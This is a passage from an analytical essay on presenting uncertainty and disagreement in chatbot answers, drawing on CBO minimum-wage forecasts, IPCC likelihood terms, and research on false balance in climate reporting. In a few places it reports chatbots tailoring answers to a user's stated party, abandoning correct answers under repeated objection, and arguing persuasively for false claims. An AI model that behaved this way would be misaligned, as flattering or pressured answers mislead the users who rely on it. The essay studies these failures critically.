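A figure like 70% works badly as a share of the range of positions, because that share can change without any change in evidence or opinion. Suppose a chatbot lists five positions: keep $7.25, or raise it to $12, $15, $17 or $25. Four of the five, or 80%, favour a rise. If the chatbot groups those four as "raise it", the share drops to 50%, and if it adds "abolish it" and "leave it to the states", the share changes again.

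The range is more useful as a list, but someone has to decide which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen range can create a false balance, and they suggest showing the support or certainty for each answer. For the wage question, that would mean putting CBO's forecasts beside the claims about jobs and a poll beside the policy options. A designer could also ask people whether the list includes their own position. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes a survey in which participants stated their position on an issue and then rated AI responses on statements such as "This AI response includes my view" and "This AI response is fair". Such ratings can show that a list has left somebody out, though people with baseless views will also object if theirs are missing.

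### How far the verdict depends on the weights

The last possible meaning is that the verdict holds for 70% of the ways someone might weigh gains against losses. In a simple version, two voters weigh CBO's pay figures differently. One counts every dollar of workers' pay equally, while the other counts a dollar lost through joblessness three times, because losing a whole wage hurts more than a modest rise helps.

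| Change in workers' pay, 2024–2033 | Equal weights | Lost pay counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| $238 billion gained at higher wages | +238 | +238 |
| $86 billion lost through reduced employment | −86 | −258 |
| Balance | +152 | −20 |

(CBO gives the first balance as $151 billion because of rounding.) The verdict changes when a lost dollar counts about 2.8 times as much as a gained one, since 238 divided by 86 is 2.77. A designer can turn this into a percentage by trying many weights on lost pay. If the weights are spread evenly from 1 to 3.5, the wage should rise in 71% of cases. If they are spread evenly from 1 to 6, the share falls to 35%. The main objection to the percentage is that it depends mostly on the range the designer picked, while the break-even weight of 2.8 does not depend on that range.

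The weights also determine how much the forecasts matter to each voter. We can roughly assume that lost pay grows in proportion to lost jobs while the gains stay the same. For the first voter, who weights them equally, the balance stays positive until job losses reach about 1.9 million, which is outside CBO's likely range. For the second voter, it turns negative at about 0.65 million, close to the average estimate. New research on employment could easily change the second voter's mind, but probably not the first's.

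Once a voter has fixed the weights, a probability makes sense again, but it still can't replace a recommendation. CBO's median loss is 0.5 million jobs, so even with triple weight on lost pay, the balance is more likely than not to be positive. Its average is negative, though, because large losses are possible. The second voter could therefore be a little over 50% sure that this would do more good than harm and still have a good reason to vote against it.

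The sum also includes only workers' pay, although CBO expects consumers to face higher prices and some business owners to earn less. According to CBO's tool, a higher minimum generally reduces average family income once these losses are included. A voter who weighs every dollar equally, whoever receives it, therefore has a reason to oppose the rise, so "equal weights" is not a neutral setting. The sliders also can't represent positions that don't involve weighing, such as the view that full-time work should always pay enough to live on, or that the state should not set wages.

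Even so, the break-even weight is the most useful of the four to someone deciding how to vote. It doesn't require the chatbot to have a view, and it shows voters which of their own judgements the answer depends on.

### A display in three parts

*Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, an article in *Psychological Science*, argues that failing to separate fact from value leads to "wasted knowledge and unnecessary dispute". The following display, which uses an invented poll, would separate fact and value for the wage question.

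| Part | What the user would read |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | If the minimum wage rose to $17 over about five years, CBO's average estimate is that 0.7 million fewer people would have jobs. There is about a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between zero and 1.4 million, and about a one-in-six chance that employment would rise. About 0.4 million fewer people would be in poverty, counting cash income before tax. These estimates date from December 2023. The effects of a law passed now would probably be smaller. |
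| Values | No forecast can tell you whether this is worth it. On CBO's figures, workers as a group gain unless you count a dollar of pay lost through joblessness as more than about 2.8 dollars gained. Prices would also rise, and some business owners would earn less. Some people support or oppose a minimum wage on principle, whatever its effects. |
| Public opinion | In a poll of US adults (invented figures), 62% favoured $17, 30% opposed it and 8% were unsure. This shows what people think, which may differ from what is right. |

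There is no overall percentage. A multi-model display could show the models' own forecasts next to CBO's in the first part and their reasons, without a count, in the second. The third part might add whether people who usually disagree with each other support the same option.

Values affect even the first row, because someone had to choose which effects to forecast. Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, questions the common picture in which science deals only in facts and values enter only when people apply those facts. CBO lists depression, suicide, school completion and crime among the outcomes that other researchers have linked to the minimum wage, but it did not estimate them. A voter who reads only about jobs and poverty may conclude that nothing else is at stake. The display should at least name what CBO left out, and a link to the definition of poverty would help too.

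Nobody seems to have tested a display like this on voters. The closest study is *AI-Voyager* (2026), in which people used two AI systems to prepare contributions to public policy. In the closing interview, researchers asked participants whether it had been hard to tell if any information was an actual policy requirement or the AI's interpretation. That distinction, between a document and a reading of it, is easier to draw than one between a forecast and a value.

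*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* offers a better method. The researchers measured the values of 121 participants with a questionnaire, then gave them AI advice on dilemmas in which two values conflicted. They wrote the advice so that either value could justify either recommendation. Before using the advice, they tested it on 42 other people, who had to identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85% of the time. This suggests that people can distinguish a recommendation from the value that supports it when the writer makes both clear.

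A test of the wage display could work the same way. One group would see "70% sure that the wage should rise" and another would see the three parts. Researchers would change only the forecast, for example from 0.7 million lost jobs to 0.2 million, and ask both groups whether they had changed their minds. If separating the parts works, voters who put a high weight on lost jobs should be more likely than other voters to change their minds, and no one should describe the poll as evidence about employment.

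## The IPCC's likelihood words and how partisans read them

The wage display could say that job losses are "likely" instead of giving odds of about five in six. Most people prefer words for uncertainty because words feel natural and exact figures can suggest too much precision, as Budescu (2016) explains in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. But readers have their own ideas of what "likely" means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments, has tried to solve this by giving its likelihood words fixed meanings. Psychologists have since tested whether readers follow those meanings on a subject that divides them politically.

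### Likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The first scale translates probabilities into words:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
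| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". In ordinary conversation, people who hear "likely" would probably assume the speaker had a reason not to say "very likely".

The second scale, confidence, has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula converts the nine combinations into the five levels, and two findings with the same combination can get different levels.

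Confidence describes how well supported a finding is, which is separate from its probability. We can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a single weak study's estimate that a voting law has a 95% chance of lowering turnout. Under the IPCC's rules, authors should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they then don't have to state the confidence. A reader who sees only "likely" therefore has to know the rules to realise that the authors consider the evidence strong. Authors also must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

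### From expert judgement to published sentence

In 2007, the IPCC reported that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" continue to become more frequent. That report predates the 2010 rules, but a similar finding today would go through the steps described in the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the panel has not formally endorsed.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected leaders of each working group select 10 to 20 for a chapter. For the finding on heat waves, these authors would compare temperature records, climate models and the physics of a warmer atmosphere. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that the authors write down their own estimates before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

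Suppose the authors settle on a probability of 90–95%. Under the rules, they should preferably print this range if they have enough information to support it, but they may write "very likely" instead. The chapter must also include a *traceable account* of the evidence and agreement behind the finding, so that readers can see how the authors reached it.

Outside experts then comment on the first official draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. A smaller group of authors writes the Summary for Policymakers, which governments negotiate line by line. If the negotiations change the summary's wording, the authors may make small changes to the chapter to match. The whole process takes three or four years.

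Governments therefore influence the final wording, and some may have more influence than others. Crippa and Bayer (2026) studied comments on the IPCC's latest summary on cutting emissions and found that its authors were more likely to accept comments from their own country's government. This is a correlation across comments in general, so it doesn't show that governments get likelihood words changed this way.

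### The first experiment with readers

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report and used a slider to estimate the probability its authors had in mind, as well as the lowest and highest values they could have meant.

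One group saw only the sentences. Another could click a button to see the IPCC's definitions. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each likelihood term, and a fourth saw a narrower range. The table gives the median best estimates for the two groups with ranges printed beside the terms and the two without.

| Term | IPCC range in 2007 | Median without printed numbers | Median with printed numbers |
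|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers' estimates were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The problem was worst for "very unlikely", which got the same median estimate as "unlikely" when the text gave no numbers. A quarter of participants gave "very likely" a value below 70%.

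Confusing wording might explain some of this. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained the word "not", as in the claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. Someone who lost track of the double negative could have answered 90% instead of 10%. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so confusing wording is probably not the main reason.

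The table of definitions helped only a little. People who couldn't open it gave lower and upper bounds that both fell within the IPCC's range 6.1% of the time, compared with 13.5% for people who could. Printing the numbers beside the words worked better. It reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who put at least two terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%.

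Surprisingly, 41% of estimates were still outside the ranges when the ranges were on the screen. Some were near misses, because 89% for "very likely" counted as an error just as 40% did. Other participants may have ignored the numbers, or given their own view of the climate instead of the IPCC's. If so, clearer definitions alone would not have corrected their estimates.

Readers did notice how precise the numbers were. For "very likely", the gap between people's lowest and highest values was 23 percentage points when they saw the IPCC's range and 11 when they saw a range 5 points wide. A chatbot can therefore convey a narrow estimate by giving a narrow range, but this would mislead people if the chatbot lacked good grounds for the estimate.

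### The test in 24 countries

For a study published in 2014, Budescu's team collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences and were randomly assigned to see either a separate table of definitions or the probability range printed beside each term.

In every sample, people again read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printed ranges brought their estimates significantly closer to the IPCC's definitions and helped them distinguish between the terms. The ranges also made readings more similar across languages, which would be useful for a chatbot that answers in dozens of languages. But most estimates still didn't match the IPCC's range. In Budescu's summary of the results, the share that did was between 16% and 48%, depending on the term and format.

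Press coverage made the problem sound even worse. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that the public read "very unlikely" as 41% on average. An average can exaggerate how badly a typical reader misunderstands such a term, because answers have much more room to be too high than too low when the correct value is near 0%. If nine people answer 5% and one misreads the sentence and answers 95%, the average is 14%. But a few high answers can't explain the whole problem, because the 2009 medians show that at least half of the readers without printed numbers gave "very unlikely" a value of 33% or more.

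### Political views and printed numbers

The 2009 experiment gave little sign that people's politics affected how they read the words. Participants who were more concerned about the environment tended to give "very likely" a higher number, but there was no consistent pattern across the terms. The sample was small and came from one university community, so it may have included few committed sceptics.

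In 2012, the team tested a nationally representative sample of Americans and did find that people's interpretations of the likelihood words were associated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. This is notable because the task was to work out what the IPCC's authors meant, which people can do even if they reject the forecast.

Printing the numbers improved interpretation regardless of people's ideology or environmental views, but it could still leave a political difference. Suppose one group reads "very likely" as 85% and another reads it as 65%. If printed numbers raise both readings by 5 points, both groups understand the sentence better but remain 20 points apart.

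People may also understand the number and still not believe it. Someone who correctly answers that the authors meant "above 90%" may think the true probability is 30%. These experiments measured only what people thought the authors meant, so they can't show whether a shared vocabulary would bring partisans closer on the facts.

### What people imagine inside a range

Even printed ranges leave some room for interpretation. CBO's forecast gives about a two-thirds chance that a $17 minimum wage would eliminate between zero and 1.4 million jobs. A supporter of the increase may think the true figure is probably near zero, and an opponent may think it is probably near 1.4 million. Both have read the range correctly, but it doesn't show which values inside it are most likely.

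*Seeing what you want to see* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of motivated reading in two studies. People's motivations and worldviews affected how they thought the probabilities were distributed within an ambiguous numerical range. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for numeracy and general reasoning ability, but weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear.

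This qualifies Budescu's advice to print ranges. Numbers rule out some misreadings, such as taking "very likely" to mean 60%, but a wide range still lets readers favour the end that suits them. A display should therefore also give the most likely value, or say that all the values are about equally likely if they are. For the wage forecast, it could give CBO's median of 0.5 million jobs beside the range.

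### How "unlikely" suggests disagreement

Two phrases can convey the same probability but leave different impressions of whether scientists agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 people in the UK read that a climate scientist had described a temperature rise as "unlikely" or as "a small possibility". Both phrases suggested a probability of roughly 20%. However, 48% of people who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility".

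In another experiment, 802 people judged a forecast, attributed to the IPCC, about whether global warming would reach 3 °C. They estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Wording of the forecast | Average number of scientists expected to agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
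| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

The differences did not depend on participants' political conservatism, their education or whether they knew of the IPCC. Some people may have counted the scientists who expect 3 °C of warming instead of those who agree with the forecast. Even so, the wording must have affected how they understood the question, since the first three versions describe about the same probability.

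In a further experiment, "unlikely" no longer significantly reduced the perceived consensus when temperature forecasts assumed high emissions and so exceeded people's expectations by more. The effect was also smaller for winter rainfall than for temperature.

The IPCC keeps likelihood and agreement on separate scales, but readers seem to infer one from the other. If three models in a multi-model display all write that a law is "unlikely" to lower turnout, some users may conclude that experts are divided, even though the models agree and "unlikely" describes only the outcome. Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a small probability" for this reason. They accept "unlikely" when the writer wants readers to dismiss a claim, for example that current climate change is natural.

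### Criticisms and the seventh assessment

Budescu wants the IPCC to change the boundaries of its terms so that they match ordinary usage and don't overlap. His team derived new boundaries from Americans' answers and tested them on Australian and British readers. About 40% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This comparison somewhat overstates the new scale's advantage, because he considers the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" much too narrow, and wider ranges contain more answers. Redefining "very likely" would also make the next report harder to compare with earlier ones. Printing the numbers seems the safer reform, since it leaves the words' meanings unchanged.

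IPCC authors don't always apply the scales in the same way either. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes complaints about inconsistent use in the fifth assessment and unclear distinctions between the scales for evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood. Authors had also come to use confidence terms, which have no numerical definition, much more often, and this continued in the special reports.

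*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* discusses the difficulty of applying the guidance to studies of whether policies worked, the use that most resembles most political questions. Evidence about a carbon tax or a voting law often comes from a few places with different rules, and it may be harder to combine than repeated temperature measurements.

Some of the criticisms have reasonable replies. Using words lets authors who have slightly different probabilities in mind agree on a sentence, and the IPCC already encourages them to give exact ranges when they can. Authors also rarely use "unlikely", the term that readers seem to find most misleading. Juanchich and colleagues found that "likely" appeared 26 times more often than "unlikely" in the sixth assessment. The 2021 report introduced "low likelihood" as an alternative, but this probably won't help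 much, because people who read that "the likelihood is low" mostly thought of reasons why the event would not happen, as they did with "unlikely".

The IPCC has apparently not replaced the 2010 rules for its seventh assessment, since the February 2026 workshop briefing still cites them as the basis for confidence statements. The workshop was held partly to recommend how systematic reviews, which search and evaluate research by a fixed procedure, could improve the assessment of uncertainty. The panel's general procedures are also due for review. Authors are already writing the assessment, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft on the physical science for 10 August to 2 October.

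### A shared vocabulary for chatbots

Chatbot companies could agree on one scale and print the numbers beside the words. This would be especially useful in a multi-model display. If two models both give a 70% probability that a voter identification law lowers turnout, but one writes "likely" and the other "possible", a user sees a disagreement that doesn't exist. If both write "likely", but one uses it for 60% and the other for 95%, the user misses a large difference. A synthesiser that compares only the words would make the same mistakes.

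The event also needs a definition. In the 2009 study, Budescu and colleagues point out that people may disagree about a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents because they have different ideas of "large", even if they agree about the probability. "The law will likely hurt turnout" has the same weakness. A better sentence, with invented figures, would be "There is a 70–80% chance that the law will lower turnout by less than one percentage point at the next general election." A separate line could describe the evidence, for example as several good studies with conflicting results.

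The companies should not copy the IPCC's overlapping ranges. If "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, a chatbot could use it for claims that are true 99% of the time and still satisfy the definition, but users would not learn that those claims are almost certain. With a range of 66–90%, the developer could test for underconfidence as well as overconfidence. If 290 of 500 claims that the chatbot called "likely" turned out to be true (58%), the chatbot would be overconfident. If 480 were true (96%), it should have used a stronger word.

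A track record of accuracy matters more for a chatbot than for the IPCC. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but readers can look up who wrote the IPCC chapter, which studies they assessed and how they answered critics. A chatbot's "likely" comes from one system within seconds, with no named author. The chatbot can list sources, but that doesn't show that it weighed them as a team of authors would. But a developer can test the chatbot on thousands of questions with known answers, which no IPCC chapter team could attempt.

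Chatbots' spontaneous hedges would not fit the IPCC's scale well without such testing. The hedged answers in Sadi and colleagues' test were right only 36% of the time, near the bottom of the scale's range for "about as likely as not", so describing them as "probably" right would have overstated their accuracy.

The IPCC's word "agreement" is even riskier to borrow. The IPCC judges agreement together with the quality and consistency of the evidence. Labelling three chatbots' matching answers "high agreement" would encourage users to treat them like an IPCC finding, even if the models only share the same errors. The label should make clear whether the studies agree or only the models do.

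Chatbots can also change their wording for each reader, unlike an IPCC report, which gives everyone the same sentence. Models changed their answers to survey questions when the person asking claimed to be a Republican or a Democrat. A shared scale would not stop a chatbot from telling a conservative that a fall in turnout is "unlikely" and a progressive that it is "likely", and it would make the inconsistent answers look more scientific.

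## Climate reporting, false balance and manufactured doubt

A display of disagreement helps citizens only if the disagreement is real, and some industries have paid to make settled questions look open. *Manufactured doubt* is a deliberately created false impression that experts disagree. The best-documented case began in December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of almost every major American cigarette maker met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to turn to public relations, according to *Fake News*, an online history of disinformation.

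John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded tobacco companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 and set out to amplify scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) describes how the industry also paid researchers and created its own organisations and journals. A 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, states that "Doubt is our product" and calls doubt a means of "establishing a controversy".

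This strategy relied on journalists. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted in LitCharts' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee Quotes in Merchants of Doubt*, write that the industry convinced the mass media that responsible journalists had to present both sides. A reporter could follow that rule in good faith and still create a false balance, making two positions look equally supported when the evidence strongly favors one.

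### Climate change in four American newspapers

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often false balance occurred in climate reporting. They searched the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal for "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. Excluding opinion pieces and letters, they found 3,543 articles and sampled about every sixth one, for a total of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to warming. In a trial run, the two researchers classified articles separately and agreed 93% of the time.

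| How the article treated human causes | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Presented only the argument that humans contribute | 5.9% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised doubts | 6.2% |

In 1988 and 1989, most coverage emphasised the human contribution to climate change. In 1990, just as scientists were setting out their agreement in the IPCC's first report, most coverage began to present the science as evenly disputed. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to growing political conflict and a small group of well-publicised sceptics. They also describe a plan by industry groups, leaked in 1998, to recruit and train sympathetic scientists. The groups intended to judge the plan's success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate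 science.

The second half of the study is weaker. Among 367 articles about how to respond to climate change, 78% gave roughly equal attention to voluntary and mandatory measures, or to cautious and urgent ones. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too, because they think scientists generally agree that mandatory action is necessary. The blog Inkstain (2008) objects that they confuse what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is right, because whether a government should force companies to cut emissions depends partly on values.

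A count of articles can't show what readers believed, either. An earlier post, Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), cited surveys in which Americans strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. But people can accept a finding and still underestimate how many experts accept it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* puts the agreement among publishing climate scientists at about 97%, and the public's estimates of it at around 57–67%.

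### Two comments and an exact count

The obvious remedy for false balance is to quote both sides and say how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works with exact numbers.

In his first three studies, nearly 800 Americans estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Critics agreed that five of the films were good and were divided over the other five. Everyone saw how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. Some participants also read labelled excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, and they distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film. The effect was largest when they had to rate each excerpt before judging the film. Participants who did this gave the good films 84.0 points on average, compared with 88.9 from those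 who saw only the counts. The two groups' scores for the films that divided critics were almost the same (53.5 and 53.8).

The fourth study used a real panel of economists, 93% of whom agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% of whom disagreed. On whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and the rest were uncertain. Each of 393 participants saw the percentages for one of four such statements, and some also read one comment from each side.

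Koehler asked participants how much the economists agreed and how likely two of them, chosen at random, were to share an opinion. Going by the percentages, that likelihood was about 87% for the carbon tax and 35% for the minimum wage. The paired comments made people perceive less agreement on the high-consensus statements but had little effect on the divided ones. People who read the comments on high-consensus statements were also less inclined to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Whether the percentages appeared before or after the comments made no significant difference to perceived agreement.

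Koehler offers several possible explanations. People may forget that someone chose a comment because it was unusual. Two opposing comments may suggest two camps of similar size. Or conflict may make people less confident about everything connected with the topic. The studies can't show which explanation is right, and the effects were mostly modest. The studies also excluded subjects on which people have strong views, so they don't show how a partisan would react.

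### Statements about the weight of evidence

Imundo (2021) ran three experiments with David Rapp of Northwestern University on how people respond to contrarian views about climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when a consensus view accompanied it and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. According to Northwestern University, people gave the contrarian less weight after a statement emphasising the broader agreement among experts.

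Giving the majority side more speakers did not have the same effect in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020). In three experiments, 887 people, mostly German university students, watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three supporters and three opponents of the vaccine, or five supporters and one opponent.

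The debate made people less willing to be vaccinated, and the five-to-one panel did not reliably protect against this effect, even when all the guests spoke. About 80% of participants in the second and third experiments could recall how many guests were on each side, so most had noticed the imbalance.

Two other measures reduced the damage. A supporter's direct reply to the opponent's claims usually helped most. A short warning before the debate that explained false balance also helped, but the effect was small and was not statistically significant for general attitudes in the third experiment. The warning did not mention vaccines or say that the coming debate was unbalanced. General advice about shared sources hardly helped readers of the Swedish tax essays, so a warning may work better when it describes a recognisable format, such as a two-sided debate.

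In the AI panel experiments, by contrast, a unanimous panel moved people much more than a divided one. The difference in tasks may explain this. People predicting a stranger's income have little to go on except the advisers' verdicts and brief reasons, whereas the vaccine opponent in the television debate made alarming claims about safety. People may remember such claims and give less weight to how many experts are on each side. A multi-model display on a political question would resemble the television debate in this respect, because models write arguments as well as verdicts.

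### Ten models split nine to one

Suppose a user asks ten models whether human activities are the main cause of recent global warming. Nine answer yes, and one attributes the warming to natural cycles. A designer could present these answers in three ways.

| Display | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Two columns | Left: "Human activities are the main cause." Right: "Natural cycles explain most of the warming." Three paragraphs of argument follow each. |
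| Count | "Nine of ten models say that human activities are the main cause. One says that natural cycles are." |
| Summary of the evidence | "Human activities are the main cause. About 97% of publishing climate scientists agree. One of the ten models credited natural cycles but cited no study that supports this." |

The two-column display gives half the space to the one model in ten that disagrees. It resembles Koehler's pair of comments but omits the percentages, which only partly corrected the impression the comments gave. A designer who picked two of the ten models at random would show this conflict one time in five, but one who always picked the two most different answers, perhaps because conflict makes the product look useful, would show it every time.

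A disagreement flag that appears whenever answers differ has a related fault, because it would mark the difference between "main cause" and "dominant cause" the same way it marks the claim about natural cycles. In one of Koehler's film studies, people who repeatedly saw opposing excerpts thought that the critics generally agreed less. A flag on every answer could likewise lead users to think that nothing is settled. A better flag would appear only when two answers can't both be true, and would quote the conflicting sentences.

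The count improves on both, but it includes the nine agreeing models as nine separate pieces of evidence. If each model is right 70% of the time on questions like this, the user knows nothing else, and all ten models are independent, a nine-to-one majority is right 99.9% of the time. But models share training data and errors. If the nine are really three independent models plus two copies of each, the vote is effectively three to one, and the majority is right 84.5% of the time. If all nine are copies of one model, the vote is effectively one to one, and the majority is right 50% of the time.

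The count can also mislead in the other direction. A user who assumes ten models represent ten climate scientists will conclude that 10% of scientists disagree, when the figure is closer to 3%. The summary in the last row avoids this by citing the scientists, but it is only reliable if the synthesiser describes the evidence correctly.

Whoever chooses the models can influence how much disagreement a display shows. An interest group could train an openly available model to dispute a finding, then press for its inclusion in the name of fairness. If the display gives each position a column, one such model would turn unanimity into a visible conflict. This would probably cost far less than the tobacco industry's research committee did, and the group would have the strongest motive to do it where the real evidence was clearest. A designer could also hide disagreement by dropping a model whose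 dissent was awkward. Operators could guard against both by publishing their criteria for choosing models and using the same panel for every question.

### Arguments for and against from one AI

A display can also create two sides from a single model prompted to argue both. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues had people judge 20 hard factual claims each, half of them false. GPT-3.5 wrote either one explanation with its own verdict, or one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. The verdict in the single explanation was right for 78% of the claims. Each group had only 16 people.

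| What people saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| The single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |

Adding the second argument raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on claims the AI got wrong, but lowered it by 14 points on claims the AI got right. With these figures, showing both sides raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. For an AI that is right on 95% of questions, as chatbots may be on basic facts, it would lower accuracy by about 12 points. People were more accurate with the Wikipedia passages than with the two arguments when the AI was wrong, and about as accurate when it was right, but reading the passages took them two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute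 for a single explanation.

When people explained how they had chosen between the two arguments, the most common reason (42%) was that one seemed stronger. Judging by apparent strength is risky because a model can make up facts to support its assigned side. When GPT-3.5 was asked to defend the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it wrote that he did, although he ranked fifth. In another 27% of explanations, people noticed that both arguments supported the same side, because the model sometimes conceded the point it was supposed to contest.

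Newer models may give fewer such clues. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans, each of whom was unsure about the theory discussed. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, and large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory. Still, a designer who asks a model for a persuasive case for each side of a settled question should expect the wrong case to persuade some people.

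### What chatbots do with settled science

By default, chatbots seldom present settled science as an open debate. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) put conspiracy theories to seven chatbots, and all of them tended to answer with facts. Two, including one in "Fun Mode", also used what the study calls "bothsidesing rhetoric", which made the theories seem somewhat credible. Gemini 1.5 Flash often avoided the subject, giving a stock refusal to 36 questions.

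UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 AI models in 13 languages for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). The best models answered 88–96% of basic questions correctly, but only 71–77% when they had to judge whether particular evidence supported a claim, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату*, 2026).

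The researchers then repeatedly contradicted correct answers from 15 models. Accuracy fell by 31–35 percentage points, and about 80% of the reversals came after the first objection. With enough attempts, every model dropped a correct answer.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) seems to contradict this. It tested how models respond when a user's question expresses doubt, as in "I think this is overblown, but...", and found that they "do not retreat toward false balance". But the two tests apply different kinds of pressure. A model can give its usual answer to a doubtful question, whereas a user who objects to that answer is asking the model to retract it.

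Collecting every model's first answer before the user can argue gives a multi-model display some protection against pressure from the user. But if the user can then reply to all the models at once, a persistent sceptic could get ten models that first answered correctly to switch to the wrong answer, and the display would show them as unanimous.

The ability to judge evidence matters even more. The synthesiser that writes the summary in the nine-to-one example must be able to tell whether a cited study supports a claim, and even the best models got this wrong about a quarter of the time. For settled questions, it would be safer for a display to quote a published assessment, such as the IPCC's, than to have a model weigh the studies itself.

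### The case for showing dissent

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much environmental regulation, called Boykoff and Boykoff's argument "a case for censorship in favor of special interests" in *Journalistic Balancing Act?*. The institute had a stake in the dispute, since their study names it among the industry lobby groups that influenced American climate policy. But the concern is valid whoever raises it, because a minority can be right, as some models were when the majority got questions about Colombian law wrong. A display that hid lone dissenters would also let its operator declare an unresolved dispute settled.

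The economists in Koehler's study were almost evenly divided on how the minimum wage affects jobs. A summary that gave only the 38% who agreed would have hidden this division and misled people. Paired comments did little harm on this question because they reflected the real division.

Trust is harder to assess. People who doubt the scientific consensus may abandon a display that never mentions their view. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which Americans checked climate claims with ChatGPT. The more they accepted the consensus, the more credible they found the material. This suggests that a summary of the evidence will be least convincing to people who doubt the consensus, though the study did not test whether mentioning their view would help. Schmid and colleagues deliberately left committed deniers out of their samples,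 so their results can't answer that question either.

Trust is also a poor goal by itself. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants reported more trust in AI after a model argued for a conspiracy theory than after one argued against it. A designer who included minority views whenever this raised trust could end up showing users false claims.

### Rules for including a minority view

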